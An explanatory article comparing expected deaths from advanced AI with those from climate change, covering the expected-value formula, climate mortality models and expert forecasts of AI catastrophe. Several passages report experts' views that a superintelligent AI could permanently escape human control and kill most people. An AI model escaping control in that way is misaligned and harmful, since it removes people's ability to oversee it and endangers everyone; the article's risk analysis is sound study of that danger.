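# Comparing expected deaths from advanced AI and from climate change

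## What does it mean to compare expected deaths from AI and from climate change?

Expected deaths are a measure of danger when the outcome is uncertain. An analyst calculates them by multiplying the deaths in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. This puts very different dangers on one scale, and people now use it to compare advanced artificial intelligence with climate change. Some developers of advanced AI believe it could kill everyone. Climate change is already killing people, through heat and other effects, and will continue to do so for decades. People who compare the two disagree about which has the higher number of expected deaths.

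In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied in public that Coxon was right and that AI might wipe out humanity. Hubinger put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The worry was superintelligence, a future AI far more capable than any human, which AI systems might themselves help to build. The British radio station Gaydio quoted Hubinger as saying that "the risk from present models is low".

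People then take a tenth of the world's population of about 8.3 billion and conclude that AI "kills 830 million people in expectation". The population figure is sound. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, lists 8,300,677,000 people for 2026, based on the UN Population Division's latest global projections, *World Population Prospects 2024*. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion, which would make the product 820 million, but that difference should not change anyone's view of AI.

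In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) did the same multiplication for a small change in the risk. Gowers wrote that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That figure is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. A cut of one part in a thousand, starting from a 10% risk, would save about 830,000. The comparison matters for people like Gowers, who until recently worried more about climate change than about AI.

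The 830 million is a probability-weighted average, not a forecast. On Hubinger's view, there is no likely future in which AI kills 830 million people and stops short of killing everybody. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, used a different number from the same statement, the billions who would die if the bad outcome happened, without adjusting for its probability. The calculation behind the 830 million also treats "more than 10%" as exactly 10%, assumes that AI kills nobody in the other 90% of cases, and counts every death as additional, although some of those people would have died in the same years anyway.

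### The general formula

An analyst counts deaths against a *baseline*, an imagined world without the hazard. *Excess deaths* are all deaths in a period minus those that would have occurred in the baseline over the same period. *Severity* is the share of the population that dies if the harmful event happens. The *time horizon* is the last year whose deaths count.

WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) defines excess deaths as the difference between the estimated total number of deaths and the number "that would have been expected in the absence of a crisis". This includes people who died because hospitals were full as well as people who died of the virus, and it subtracts deaths that the pandemic prevented. "Expected" refers here to the baseline, whereas in "expected deaths from AI" it refers to weighting possible death tolls by their probability.

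With these terms the general formula is as follows. For each scenario, take all the deaths up to the horizon, subtract the baseline deaths up to the horizon, and multiply by the scenario's probability. Then add over all scenarios. In symbols:

E(H) = Σᵢ pᵢ × [Dᵢ(H) − B(H)]

Here pᵢ is the probability of scenario i, Dᵢ(H) is the number of people who die in that scenario between now and the horizon H, B(H) is the number who die in the baseline over the same years, and Σ means "add up over every scenario". Strictly, the result is expected *excess* deaths, though people usually leave out "excess".

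The scenarios must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to one, so the list has to include the scenario in which nothing goes wrong. It should also include a residual category, with its own probability, for everything the analyst has not thought of, as Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Critics of nuclear safety studies had complained that no list of accidents is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but replied that the same is true of whatever one does instead of building reactors.

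To illustrate the formula, suppose a town of 10,000 people lies below an old dam. If the dam holds, 1,000 of them will die over the next ten years (ignoring births and moves). There is a 2% chance that the dam breaks, and for simplicity we assume this could only happen at the start of the decade. The flood would drown 4,000 people, a severity of 40%. Of the 6,000 survivors, 600 would die of ordinary causes during the decade.

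| Scenario | Probability | Deaths in ten years | Excess over baseline | Probability × excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam holds | 0.98 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Dam breaks | 0.02 | 4,600 | 3,600 | 72 |

Expected deaths from the dam are 72. The quick method, 2% of 4,000, gives 80 because it includes the 400 drowned people who would have died within the decade anyway.

The same correction is small for Hubinger's figure, at least over a short period. At the UN's projected death rate of 7.7 per 1,000, about 64 million people die each year from ordinary causes, or some 640 million in ten years. If extinction came at the start of the decade, the corrected ten-year count would be roughly 770 million expected deaths instead of 830 million.

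There is no scenario in which 72 people in the town die because of the dam. Suppose that smoke from a kiln is certain to cause 72 excess deaths in the same town over the same ten years. The kiln and the dam then have the same expected deaths, but few people would consider them the same kind of problem. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick called it misleading to define risk as probability *times* consequence. They preferred probability *and* consequence, meaning the whole list of scenarios, which an analyst can draw as a curve. *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter from TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, uses the expected value as its main definition but warns that one number cannot show whether a risk consists of many small losses or a few enormous ones. Engineers therefore often plot an FN curve as well, which shows the probability of more than N deaths for each value of N.

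The warning applies especially strongly to climate change and AI, because climate change looks much like the kiln and AI like the dam.

### A stream of deaths and a single event

Climate change is already killing people. Heat alone now kills an average of 546,000 people a year, according to *Annual heat-related deaths surge to 546 000 in the last decade*, the Potsdam Institute's summary of the Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health. This total includes heat deaths that would have happened without warming. Researchers can estimate how many deaths warming added by comparing death records with temperatures, and they can correct the estimate as each year's data come in. Nearly every climate scenario includes some excess deaths. The uncertainty is about how many, and it is spread over many scenarios with different amounts of warming and protection.

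Nearly all the expected deaths from AI come from one scenario, human extinction, and nothing like it has ever happened. If AI were also certain to kill a million people over the decade through accidents and through criminals who use it to make weapons, the total would rise only from 830 million to about 831 million. Halving the probability assigned to extinction would remove 415 million expected deaths, even though only someone's opinion had changed.

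Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks this is reason enough not to publish such numbers. Gold points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists making forecasts during the pandemic could study populations, compare earlier outbreaks and rely on tested biological mechanisms. Hubinger's 10% has no such data behind it and is a degree of belief based on prior assumptions and judgment, but the public hears it as an expert measurement.

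Gold is right about the evidence, but on Kaplan and Garrick's account the number still has a meaning. They separate two ideas that are both called "probability". A *frequency* is the measurable result of repeated trials. A *probability*, in their usage, is a state of confidence, and it applies to one-time events as well. They define it with a lottery in which coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000 are mixed in a basket and someone draws one blindfolded. Giving something a probability of 10% means being as confident of it as of drawing a number no higher than 100. The risk theorist Terje Aven (2010) describes the same division as common practice, with subjective probabilities used for unique situations and frequencies used where similar situations recur.

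The lottery gives Hubinger's figure a clear meaning, but no reason to believe it. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, has said that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Multiplying that guess by 8.3 billion produces another guess, which looks much more solid than it is.

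Estimates of climate deaths through the end of the century also involve a good deal of judgment. Heat deaths in the 2080s, for example, will depend on how much carbon people burn and how rich and well protected they are by then, and because the decade will happen only once, no one can measure how often each outcome occurs. But climate estimates start from something researchers have observed, such as heat deaths in the 2010s, and AI extinction estimates do not.

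### Five choices

Two people can use the same formula and world population and still get totals that differ a thousandfold, because each also has to make choices about probability, severity, averaging, baseline and time horizon.

Experts disagree almost completely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Scribner reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Nolan (2026) notes an estimate between these views in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*: in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe.

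Careless multiplication distorts estimates of expected deaths most when the severity of the outcome is unclear. "Doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, and the last of these need not kill anyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Multiplying that by the world's population gives more than two billion expected deaths, but his statement was not about deaths. People who do mean deaths also differ on how many. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects that superintelligence without better alignment would permanently escape human control, and Axios quotes him as saying that "most people could die" if that happened. If "most" means 60%, a 10% chance of that outcome comes to about 500 million expected deaths.

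Averaging is necessary because no single estimate is widely accepted. Anyone who wants one number for AI must combine Yampolskiy's figure with LeCun's and decide how much an extreme opinion may affect the result. Anyone applying the formula to climate change must average across emissions scenarios, which are assumed future paths of greenhouse gas emissions. Researchers usually publish projections for several scenarios without saying how probable each one is, so the person applying the formula has to supply those probabilities.

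The choice of baseline matters a great deal for AI. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) considers the fear that AI will help somebody design a virus that kills everyone. Benthall argues that if such a virus is possible, people without AI might also invent it, somewhat later. The baseline would then include the same catastrophe, so the formula would attribute billions of deaths to AI if the count stops before that later date, but almost none if it stops afterward.

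Choosing a time horizon involves two decisions, according to *The role of time in risk and risk analysis* by Logan, Aven and colleagues. An analyst has to fix the period in which the harmful event may occur, and how long after the event to keep counting deaths. The paper's example is Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. Counting for one month after the storm gives 534 excess deaths, while counting for six months gives 1,654, because people kept dying from failed infrastructure and bad water. For sudden extinction, the first decision matters a great deal and the second hardly matters, since all the deaths come at once. For climate change it is nearly the reverse, because the carbon dioxide that people emit this year will still be warming the planet and killing people long after Hubinger's decade is over.

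## How are expected deaths from climate change estimated?

To estimate future deaths from climate change, researchers usually link several models. They start from an emissions scenario, calculate how much warming it would cause, and apply a curve that relates temperature to death rates by age and region. They then allow for people becoming richer and better adapted to heat, and multiply the change in the death rate by the projected population. Some researchers also include deaths from hunger and disease, and at least one well-known estimate is not based on these models. Published totals range from a few million deaths to a billion.

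### From emissions to deaths

Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, followed all these steps for the Climate Impact Lab, a group of economists and climate scientists. They used two standard emissions scenarios, RCP8.5, in which fossil fuel emissions grow very fast, and RCP4.5, a moderate scenario in which emissions stabilise.

Climate models differ in how much warming they project from the same emissions, so the team used 33 projections for each scenario. The team included twelve with unusually weak or strong warming because the standard models underestimate the chance of extremes. Each projection gives daily temperatures up to 2100, which the team applied to 24,378 regions about the size of a US county.

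The curve comes from death records in 40 countries with 38% of the world's population. Carleton and colleagues compared each district with itself in different years. The timing of hot years is close to random, so if more people die in a district's hot years, the heat is probably the reason. The curve is U-shaped, with death rates lowest at a mild temperature and higher on hotter or colder days, especially for people over 64. In that age group, one day at 35 °C raises the world's average death rate by about 10 per 100,000, compared with a day at the safest local temperature.

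Many of the hottest and poorest countries have no usable death records. The team estimated these countries' curves from their incomes and climates, using the pattern found elsewhere. They estimated that a very hot day is about 50% deadlier for older people in places without records than in places with them. Earlier estimates relied mostly on rich countries with mild climates, so they may have been too low.

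Very hot days kill fewer people in Houston than in cooler Seattle, partly because Houston has prepared for them. To allow for such adaptation, Carleton and colleagues assumed that as a region warms and grows richer, its curve of deaths against temperature will flatten to resemble those of regions already warm and rich. This is the least secure step in the estimate because it depends on comparing places that may differ in other ways too, and no death records exist for one place under two very different climates. Without adaptation or income growth, climate change under RCP8.5 would add 221 deaths per 100,000 people a year by 2100. Income growth lowers this to 104, and adaptation lowers it further to 73.

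The baseline is a world with the same income growth but no further change in climate, so lives that air conditioning would have saved anyway do not count as a benefit of warming. The count also leaves out what people pay to protect themselves. Rich countries bear most of that cost, while more of the harm in poor countries takes the form of deaths.

The last step is to multiply by population. With a round figure of 10 billion people in 2100, the calculation is:

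73 / 100,000 × 10,000,000,000 = 7,300,000 deaths a year

Under RCP4.5 the increase is 11 per 100,000, or 1.1 million deaths a year.

The figure of 73 deaths per 100,000 is the mean of about 1,000 simulations, which combined different climate projections with different plausible versions of the curve. The median is only 42, because a minority of simulations gave very high death rates. The median better describes a typical result, but expected deaths require the mean, which weights every outcome, including the very bad ones, by its probability. The 7.3 million figure is therefore an expected value, but only for a world that follows RCP8.5. Under RCP8.5, the middle 80% of simulations range from 22 *fewer* deaths per 100,000 to 197 more. Under RCP4.5, they range from 36 fewer to 62 more.

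### Heat and cold

The results can be negative because warming also prevents deaths from cold, and cold now kills far more people than heat. *Managing and Mitigating the Health Risks of Climate Change* describes a study of 74 million deaths in 384 locations, mostly in richer countries, between 1985 and 2012. Cold accounted for 7.29% of the deaths and heat for 0.42%. The study had no data on influenza, which spreads in winter, so influenza may have caused some of the deaths attributed to cold.

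The net effect of warming on deaths depends on how much heat deaths and cold deaths each change, not on these percentages alone. Carleton and colleagues include both, and in their average result the additional heat deaths outnumber the prevented cold deaths. The balance varies between places. Under RCP8.5, Accra in Ghana would have about 140 more deaths per 100,000 people each year by 2100, while Berlin would have about 150 fewer. Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* makes the same comparison by income and reports an increase of 106.7 per 100,000 in low-income countries and a decrease of 25.2 in high-income ones.

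Not all local studies fit this pattern. *Temperature-attributable mortality projections under scenarios of climate change for Oslo, Norway* projects that, under RCP8.5, the share of deaths due to cold will fall from 7.2% in the 2010s to 5.9% in the 2090s, while the share due to heat will rise from 1.8% to 5.4%. Even in a city as cold as Oslo, the additional heat deaths would then outnumber the cold deaths avoided. The margins of error are too wide for this result to refute the projection for Berlin. *Future temperature-related mortality in Latin American cities under climate change*, which covers 326 cities, projects that the two effects will roughly cancel out by the middle of the century under RCP8.5, with heat's share of deaths rising by 1.20 percentage points and cold's share falling by 1.38.

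### Adding up the century

An annual rate for 2100 is not a total for the century. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, calculated one by adding deaths from temperature to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. Bressler surveyed 100 studies, chose the three that came closest to a global projection, and fitted a curve through their results:

δ(T) = β₁T + β₂T²

Here T is the warming since preindustrial times in degrees Celsius, δ(T) is the proportional increase in the world's death rate, and β₁ and β₂ are constants chosen to fit the three studies. At 4.1 °C of warming, the death rate rises by 3.8%. Multiplying that increase by the number of people who would die anyway gives the additional deaths for the year.

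The squared term makes each further degree more deadly than the one before. Bressler's central estimate is around 100,000 deaths a year below 2 °C and more than four million at 4 °C. The total for 2020 to 2100 is 83 million deaths if warming reaches 4.1 °C by 2100, and 9 million if it is limited to 2.4 °C. Most of the 83 million would die late in the century. The annual toll reaches 4.6 million at the end, and a steady rise from zero to that level would have totaled about 184 million. Bressler calls these excess deaths but defines them as deaths that come earlier than they otherwise would, so they are premature deaths.

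Bressler's curve is based on three studies, one of which is an earlier version of the Climate Impact Lab's work, so Bressler's total does not independently confirm that work. Of the other two studies, one ignores adaptation and covers regions with only about 40% of the world's population, and the other counts heat deaths but not the cold deaths that warming prevents. Removing either of these two makes the estimated harm slightly larger, so neither explains the high result. The low end of Bressler's range is below zero, as it is for Carleton and colleagues.

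The "mortality cost of carbon" in the title is the number of deaths caused by one additional metric ton of carbon dioxide. On the 4.1 °C path, it is 0.000226, or one death by 2100 for every 4,434 tons emitted in 2020. That is roughly the lifetime emissions of three and a half Americans.

### Hunger and disease

Temperature is only one of the ways climate change kills people. The most quoted estimate that includes other causes is from the World Health Organization's *Quantitative risk assessment of the effects of climate change* (2014), which gives about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, or five million over the two decades. This is relative to a future with the same population and economic growth but the climate of 1961 to 1990.

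WHO's researchers built a separate model for each cause of death. For hunger, they estimated how climate change would affect harvests and food trade, how many calories people in each country would have, how many children would be stunted as a result, and how many of those children would die. For heat, they took a curve from Japanese death records, applied it to everyone over 65 in the world, and assumed that people would adapt halfway to the new temperatures. The main results for 2030 were:

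| Cause | Additional deaths in 2030 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Undernutrition, children under 5 | 95,000 | −120,000 to 310,000 |
| Malaria | 60,000 | 38,000 to 117,000 |
| Diarrhoea, children under 15 | 48,000 | 21,000 to 68,000 |
| Heat, people over 65 | 38,000 | 27,000 to 48,000 |

Dengue adds only about 260 deaths. The estimate for child deaths from hunger is the largest and the least certain, and its range includes the possibility that climate change reduces these deaths. By 2050, the toll from heat passes 100,000, while the toll from hunger and diarrhoea falls because WHO expects far fewer children to die of these causes overall. The figures use one fairly high emissions scenario, but a different scenario would change them little before 2050, since the climate takes decades to respond to emissions.

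WHO presented 250,000 deaths a year as a partial toll. Its researchers could not model river floods, water shortages, major heatwaves, economic damage, migration or war, and they assumed that no society would suffer a sudden breakdown. Live Science's *More Than 250,000 People May Die Each Year Due to Climate Change* reports that a 2019 review in *The New England Journal of Medicine* called the figure a "conservative estimate". Andrew Haines, an epidemiologist who co-wrote the review, pointed out that WHO had left out people driven from their homes and farm workers who produce less in the heat. WHO's fact sheet *Climate change* (2023) still used the figure.

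Including these causes could raise the total a great deal, but nobody knows by how much. For example, a drought that leads to a war may kill far more people than the heat does. To count those deaths, a researcher has to estimate how likely the war would have been without the drought, and there is no curve relating drought to war comparable to the one relating temperature to deaths.

### Deaths so far

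The biologist Colin Carlson estimated in *After millions of preventable deaths* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) that climate change has killed about four million people since 2000. He extended an older calculation rather than counting deaths. Grist's *Climate change has killed 4 million people since 2000* calls that calculation the "McMichael standard", after its lead author. McMichael's team had used models to estimate that climate change killed 166,000 people in 2000, and 24 years at that rate gives almost exactly four million deaths. The New York Times' *Just How Many People Will Die From Climate Change?* (2024) lists the causes as malnutrition, floods, diarrhoea, malaria and cardiovascular disease.

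Researchers now have a better method, called *impact attribution*. They first work out how deaths depend on the weather, then use climate models to reconstruct what the weather would have been without human emissions. The difference in deaths between the actual world and the reconstructed one is the toll of climate change. Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Health losses attributed to anthropogenic climate change*, combined the five major global estimates of this kind:

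| Cause | Deaths a year | Years studied |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution from wildfires | 12,566 | 2010–2019 |
| Heat, in 43 countries | 9,702 | 1991–2018 |
| Dengue | 3,925 | 1995–2014 |
| Extreme weather other than heatwaves | 2,560 | 2000–2019 |
| Malaria | 2,366 | 2010–2015 |
| Total | 31,119 | |

The total is less than a fifth of McMichael's 166,000, but the two cover different causes. About three quarters of the deaths in McMichael's estimate came from malnutrition and diarrhoea, and no attribution study has estimated deaths from either. Without them, the older figure falls to roughly 41,000. The estimates also differ for some causes that both include. McMichael's team attributed 27,000 malaria deaths a year to climate change, more than ten times the newer estimate. For dengue, the newer estimate is far higher than the 258 deaths a year that WHO projected for 2030.

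Some of the attribution figures are rough. For dengue, Carlson and colleagues multiplied about 21,800 deaths a year by 18%, an estimate of the share of cases that climate change causes. For malaria, they assumed that deaths rise in proportion to infections among African children. The uncertainty range for malaria runs from about 4,900 lives saved each year to 19,400 lost.

The heat figure is probably too low for today's climate. *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* attributes 233,626 heat deaths in European cities alone between 2000 and 2025 to human-caused warming, or about 9,000 a year. The share of heat deaths there caused by this warming rose from 39% in 2000 to 68% in 2025. The total does not subtract deaths avoided because of milder winters.

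*People are dying from climate change. But how many?* (Harvey, 2025) reports that a team is preparing the Global Burden of Climate Change Study, which may soon provide a fuller total and replace the estimates WHO issued more than twenty years ago. For now, the estimate of four million deaths is a projection from old models, and the figure of 31,119 deaths a year is a partial count that excludes hunger.

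### Counting every temperature death

Some of the largest annual figures, such as the Lancet Countdown's 546,000 heat deaths, include people who would have died even without warming. The Lancet's press release *Climate change inaction being paid for in millions of lives every year* (2025) reports that the rate of heat deaths has risen by 23% since the 1990s. At the 1990s rate, heat would still have killed about 440,000 people a year. The press release also cites 2.5 million annual deaths from air pollution caused by fossil fuels, but these deaths result from the pollution rather than from warming.

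The difference matters even more in projections, because the world's population is ageing and old people are more vulnerable to both heat and cold. *Atmospheric health burden across the century and the accelerating impact of temperature* (Pozzer, Steffens and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, under a middle scenario, total deaths from heat and cold rise from 1.6 million a year around 2000 to 10.8 million around 2090. The main cause of the increase is ageing, rather than climate change. Deaths from cold also rise fivefold, even though the world gets warmer.

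Projected deaths from temperature depend on the population's age as well as on warming. In a scenario with strong climate policies and less warming, temperature kills 14.5 million people a year around 2090, almost four million more than in the middle scenario, because the average person is 56 years old instead of 46. Pozzer and colleagues also kept death rates at each age constant, which ignores future improvements in health care. They note that projected improvements could lower the result by about 40%.

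Their figures still allow a crude estimate of how many deaths additional warming causes. In the hottest scenario, temperature kills 17.3 million people a year, 2.8 million more than in the scenario with strong climate policies. The two scenarios have populations of similar size and age, so most of the difference probably comes from the additional warming.

A more careful way to separate the effects of warming and population change is to run the same projection twice. *An Estimation of Future Heat- and Cold-Associated Mortality* does this for the 15 largest German cities, first changing both population and temperature, then changing only the population and keeping temperatures as they were from 2000 to 2014. Subtracting the second result from the first gives the deaths due to warming. Estimates of expected deaths from climate change need this subtraction because the ageing population belongs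 in the baseline.

### The billion-death estimate

The highest well-known figure comes from a rule of thumb that burning 1,000 tons of carbon causes one premature death. *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* (Parncutt, 2019) suggested that burning about a trillion tons, enough to warm the world by 2 °C, would cause roughly a billion premature deaths over one to two centuries. Parncutt, who works at the University of Graz's Centre for Systematic Musicology, later restated the rule with the engineer Joshua Pearce.

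The figure of a billion deaths is a tenth of the largest population the world is expected to reach. Parncutt describes it as an order-of-magnitude estimate, between a likely best case of 300 million and a likely worst case of three billion. The "1,000-ton rule" comes from dividing the carbon by this same billion deaths, so applying the rule to the world's emissions is not evidence that a billion people will die.

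The main objection is that this number is far higher than any researchers have modelled. Bressler estimates 9 million deaths by 2100 for slightly more warming (2.4 °C), less than a hundredth as many. A billion deaths over one to two centuries would average five to ten million a year, 20 to 40 times WHO's estimate for 2030 to 2050, which already includes malaria and child hunger.

Parncutt's figure counts different deaths from those in Bressler's model. Most would result from poverty around and after 2100, as shortages of food and water lead to hunger, disease, violence and migration. Bressler's model leaves out these causes and stops in 2100. These omissions are good reasons to think that the modelled totals are too low, but they do not show that the missing deaths outnumber the modelled ones by a hundred to one, which would take evidence about famine and war. Parncutt also argues that governments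 need a predicted death toll to make policy, even if nobody can make it precise.

Bressler's mortality cost of carbon is close to Parncutt's rate but does not support the rule. Bressler's figure is one death per 4,434 tons of carbon dioxide, which contain about 1,200 tons of carbon because carbon dioxide weighs about 3.7 times as much as the carbon in it. But this rate applies to one *additional* ton on a path to 4.1 °C, where each bit of warming does unusual harm. On the 2.4 °C path, the rate is one death per 2,500 tons of carbon or so. Multiplying the rate for an additional ton by all the carbon the world burns is also invalid. For a trillion tons, this would give more than 800 million deaths, ten times Bressler's own total for a much hotter world.

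### Why the totals differ

The main estimates measure different things over different periods:

| Source | Estimate | Period and scenario | Deaths included | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 250,000 a year | 2030–2050, fairly high emissions | Hunger, malaria, diarrhoea, dengue, heat | Models for each cause |
| Carleton and colleagues | 7.3 million a year; 1.1 million with moderate emissions | 2100, for 10 billion people | Heat, minus prevented cold deaths | Temperature model |
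| Bressler | 83 million in total; 9 million at 2.4 °C | 2020–2100, 4.1 °C | Temperature | Curve fitted to three studies |
| Pozzer and colleagues | 10.8 million a year | Around 2090, middle scenario | All heat and cold deaths, with or without warming | Temperature model |
| Carlson | 4 million in total | 2000–2024 | Mainly hunger, diarrhoea and malaria | Older model, extended |
| Parncutt | 1 billion in total | One to two centuries, 2 °C | Mainly poverty, hunger and violence | Rule of thumb |

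Some estimates seem to conflict only because they cover different periods. WHO's 250,000 deaths a year is far below Carleton and colleagues' 7.3 million, but it applies to a cooler world half a century earlier. Bressler's curve gives only about 100,000 temperature deaths a year below 2 °C of warming, so WHO's figure is not especially low for its period.

Better data explain another part of the range. FUND, an older economic model that governments have used to set a price on carbon, projects 0.33 additional deaths per 100,000 people in 2100, while Carleton and colleagues project 73, more than 200 times as many. FUND's estimates of temperature-related deaths came from only 20 cities, mostly in wealthy places with mild climates. The two projections also use different emissions scenarios, so the comparison is not exact, but a gap this large shows how much the estimates depend on having death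 records from hot and poor countries.

Among the newer temperature models, the emissions scenario makes the largest difference. Changing from very high to moderate emissions divides Carleton and colleagues' result by almost seven, and limiting warming to 2.4 °C divides Bressler's by nine. By comparison, ignoring adaptation and income growth multiplies the result by three. People quote the high-emissions figures most, yet Pozzer and colleagues call the closest current equivalent of RCP8.5 "highly unlikely". Using 83 million as the expected death toll therefore treats a very hot future as certain, while using 9 million assumes that the world will cut emissions sharply and that famine, war and displacement will add no deaths.

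## Where do the probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from?

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so researchers can't estimate the probability of one from death records, the way they do for heat. Published figures come from four kinds of source. Surveys show what a large group of researchers believe. Forecasting tournaments and panels show what people believe after they have studied a question, written down their reasons and, in some cases, argued with people who disagree. A decomposition splits the path to catastrophe into steps, gives each step a probability and multiplies them. A reference-class estimate starts from how often similar events have happened before.

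Most figures in the news are one person's opinion, like Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade", and people attach different conditions to them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two others. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects regulation could consistently believe both estimates.

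### Forecasts from 2026

The newest detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to track opinion about AI over time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's experts as AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

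Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel forecast global catastrophes, with results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A catastrophe here means a five-year period in which more than a tenth of the people alive at its start die. Forecasters gave one probability for a catastrophe from any cause and another for a catastrophe that AI directly causes. They answered separately for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI:

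| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk five times as high for 2050 and 2100. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

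Under rapid progress, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated the share of total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Some experts who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. This makes deaths "from AI" difficult to count, since a war that AI helped to start could be classified as either an AI catastrophe or a war.

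The definition also has a small flaw. Read literally, it includes deaths from ordinary causes, and at today's death rate almost 4% of humanity dies in any five years. A disaster that killed about another 6% would then meet the 10% threshold. Most forecasters probably ignored this and imagined a disaster that kills 10% by itself.

Combining these forecasts into a single probability requires knowing how likely each speed of progress is. An earlier LEAP wave asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. *Introducing LEAP* reported these as the chances the average expert gave to each scenario, but the institute corrected the wording after a reader objected that nobody had asked the experts for those probabilities. An expert could be sure that 23% of the panel will choose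 "rapid" without thinking that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening.

If someone uses the figures as probabilities anyway, the remaining 49% goes to a scenario of moderate progress. The risk in that scenario is presumably between the other two, so the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is:

0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × (2% to 10%) ≈ 4% to 8%

This estimate is probably too low now, because the weights date from 2025 and AI has progressed faster than the panel expected. In the same survey wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026).

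The experts on the panel also disagree a lot, so the median of 10% is a poor guide to what any particular expert believes. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts.

In the latest survey of AI researchers, published in November 2026, more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This shows that many researchers are worried, but it does not imply any particular probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may still want to slow down because so much is at stake, and someone who puts it at 20% may think a slowdown would not work.

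Another study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. The researchers ran three rounds and published only aggregate results, to limit the influence of private interests (University of Queensland, 2026). The study covered 272 experts and found that catastrophic risks from AI are far above the levels people normally tolerate, according to MIT Sloan. Anonymity helps when the experts work for AI companies, but it doesn't make up for evidence that all of them lack.

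### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's best-known study is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes it as bringing together superforecasters and experts on the risks in question. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance that it would cause extinction, which included any event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

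The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. The experts' figures were about six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction.

Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward forecasters for accuracy, so the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards them for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. If forecasters expect the others to try to answer accurately, their best strategy is to do the same. But the method also rewards guessing the conventional opinion, and a forecaster who is right when all the others are wrong will score badly.

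Participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, and the organisers offered prizes for persuasive arguments. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may not be typical of their field.

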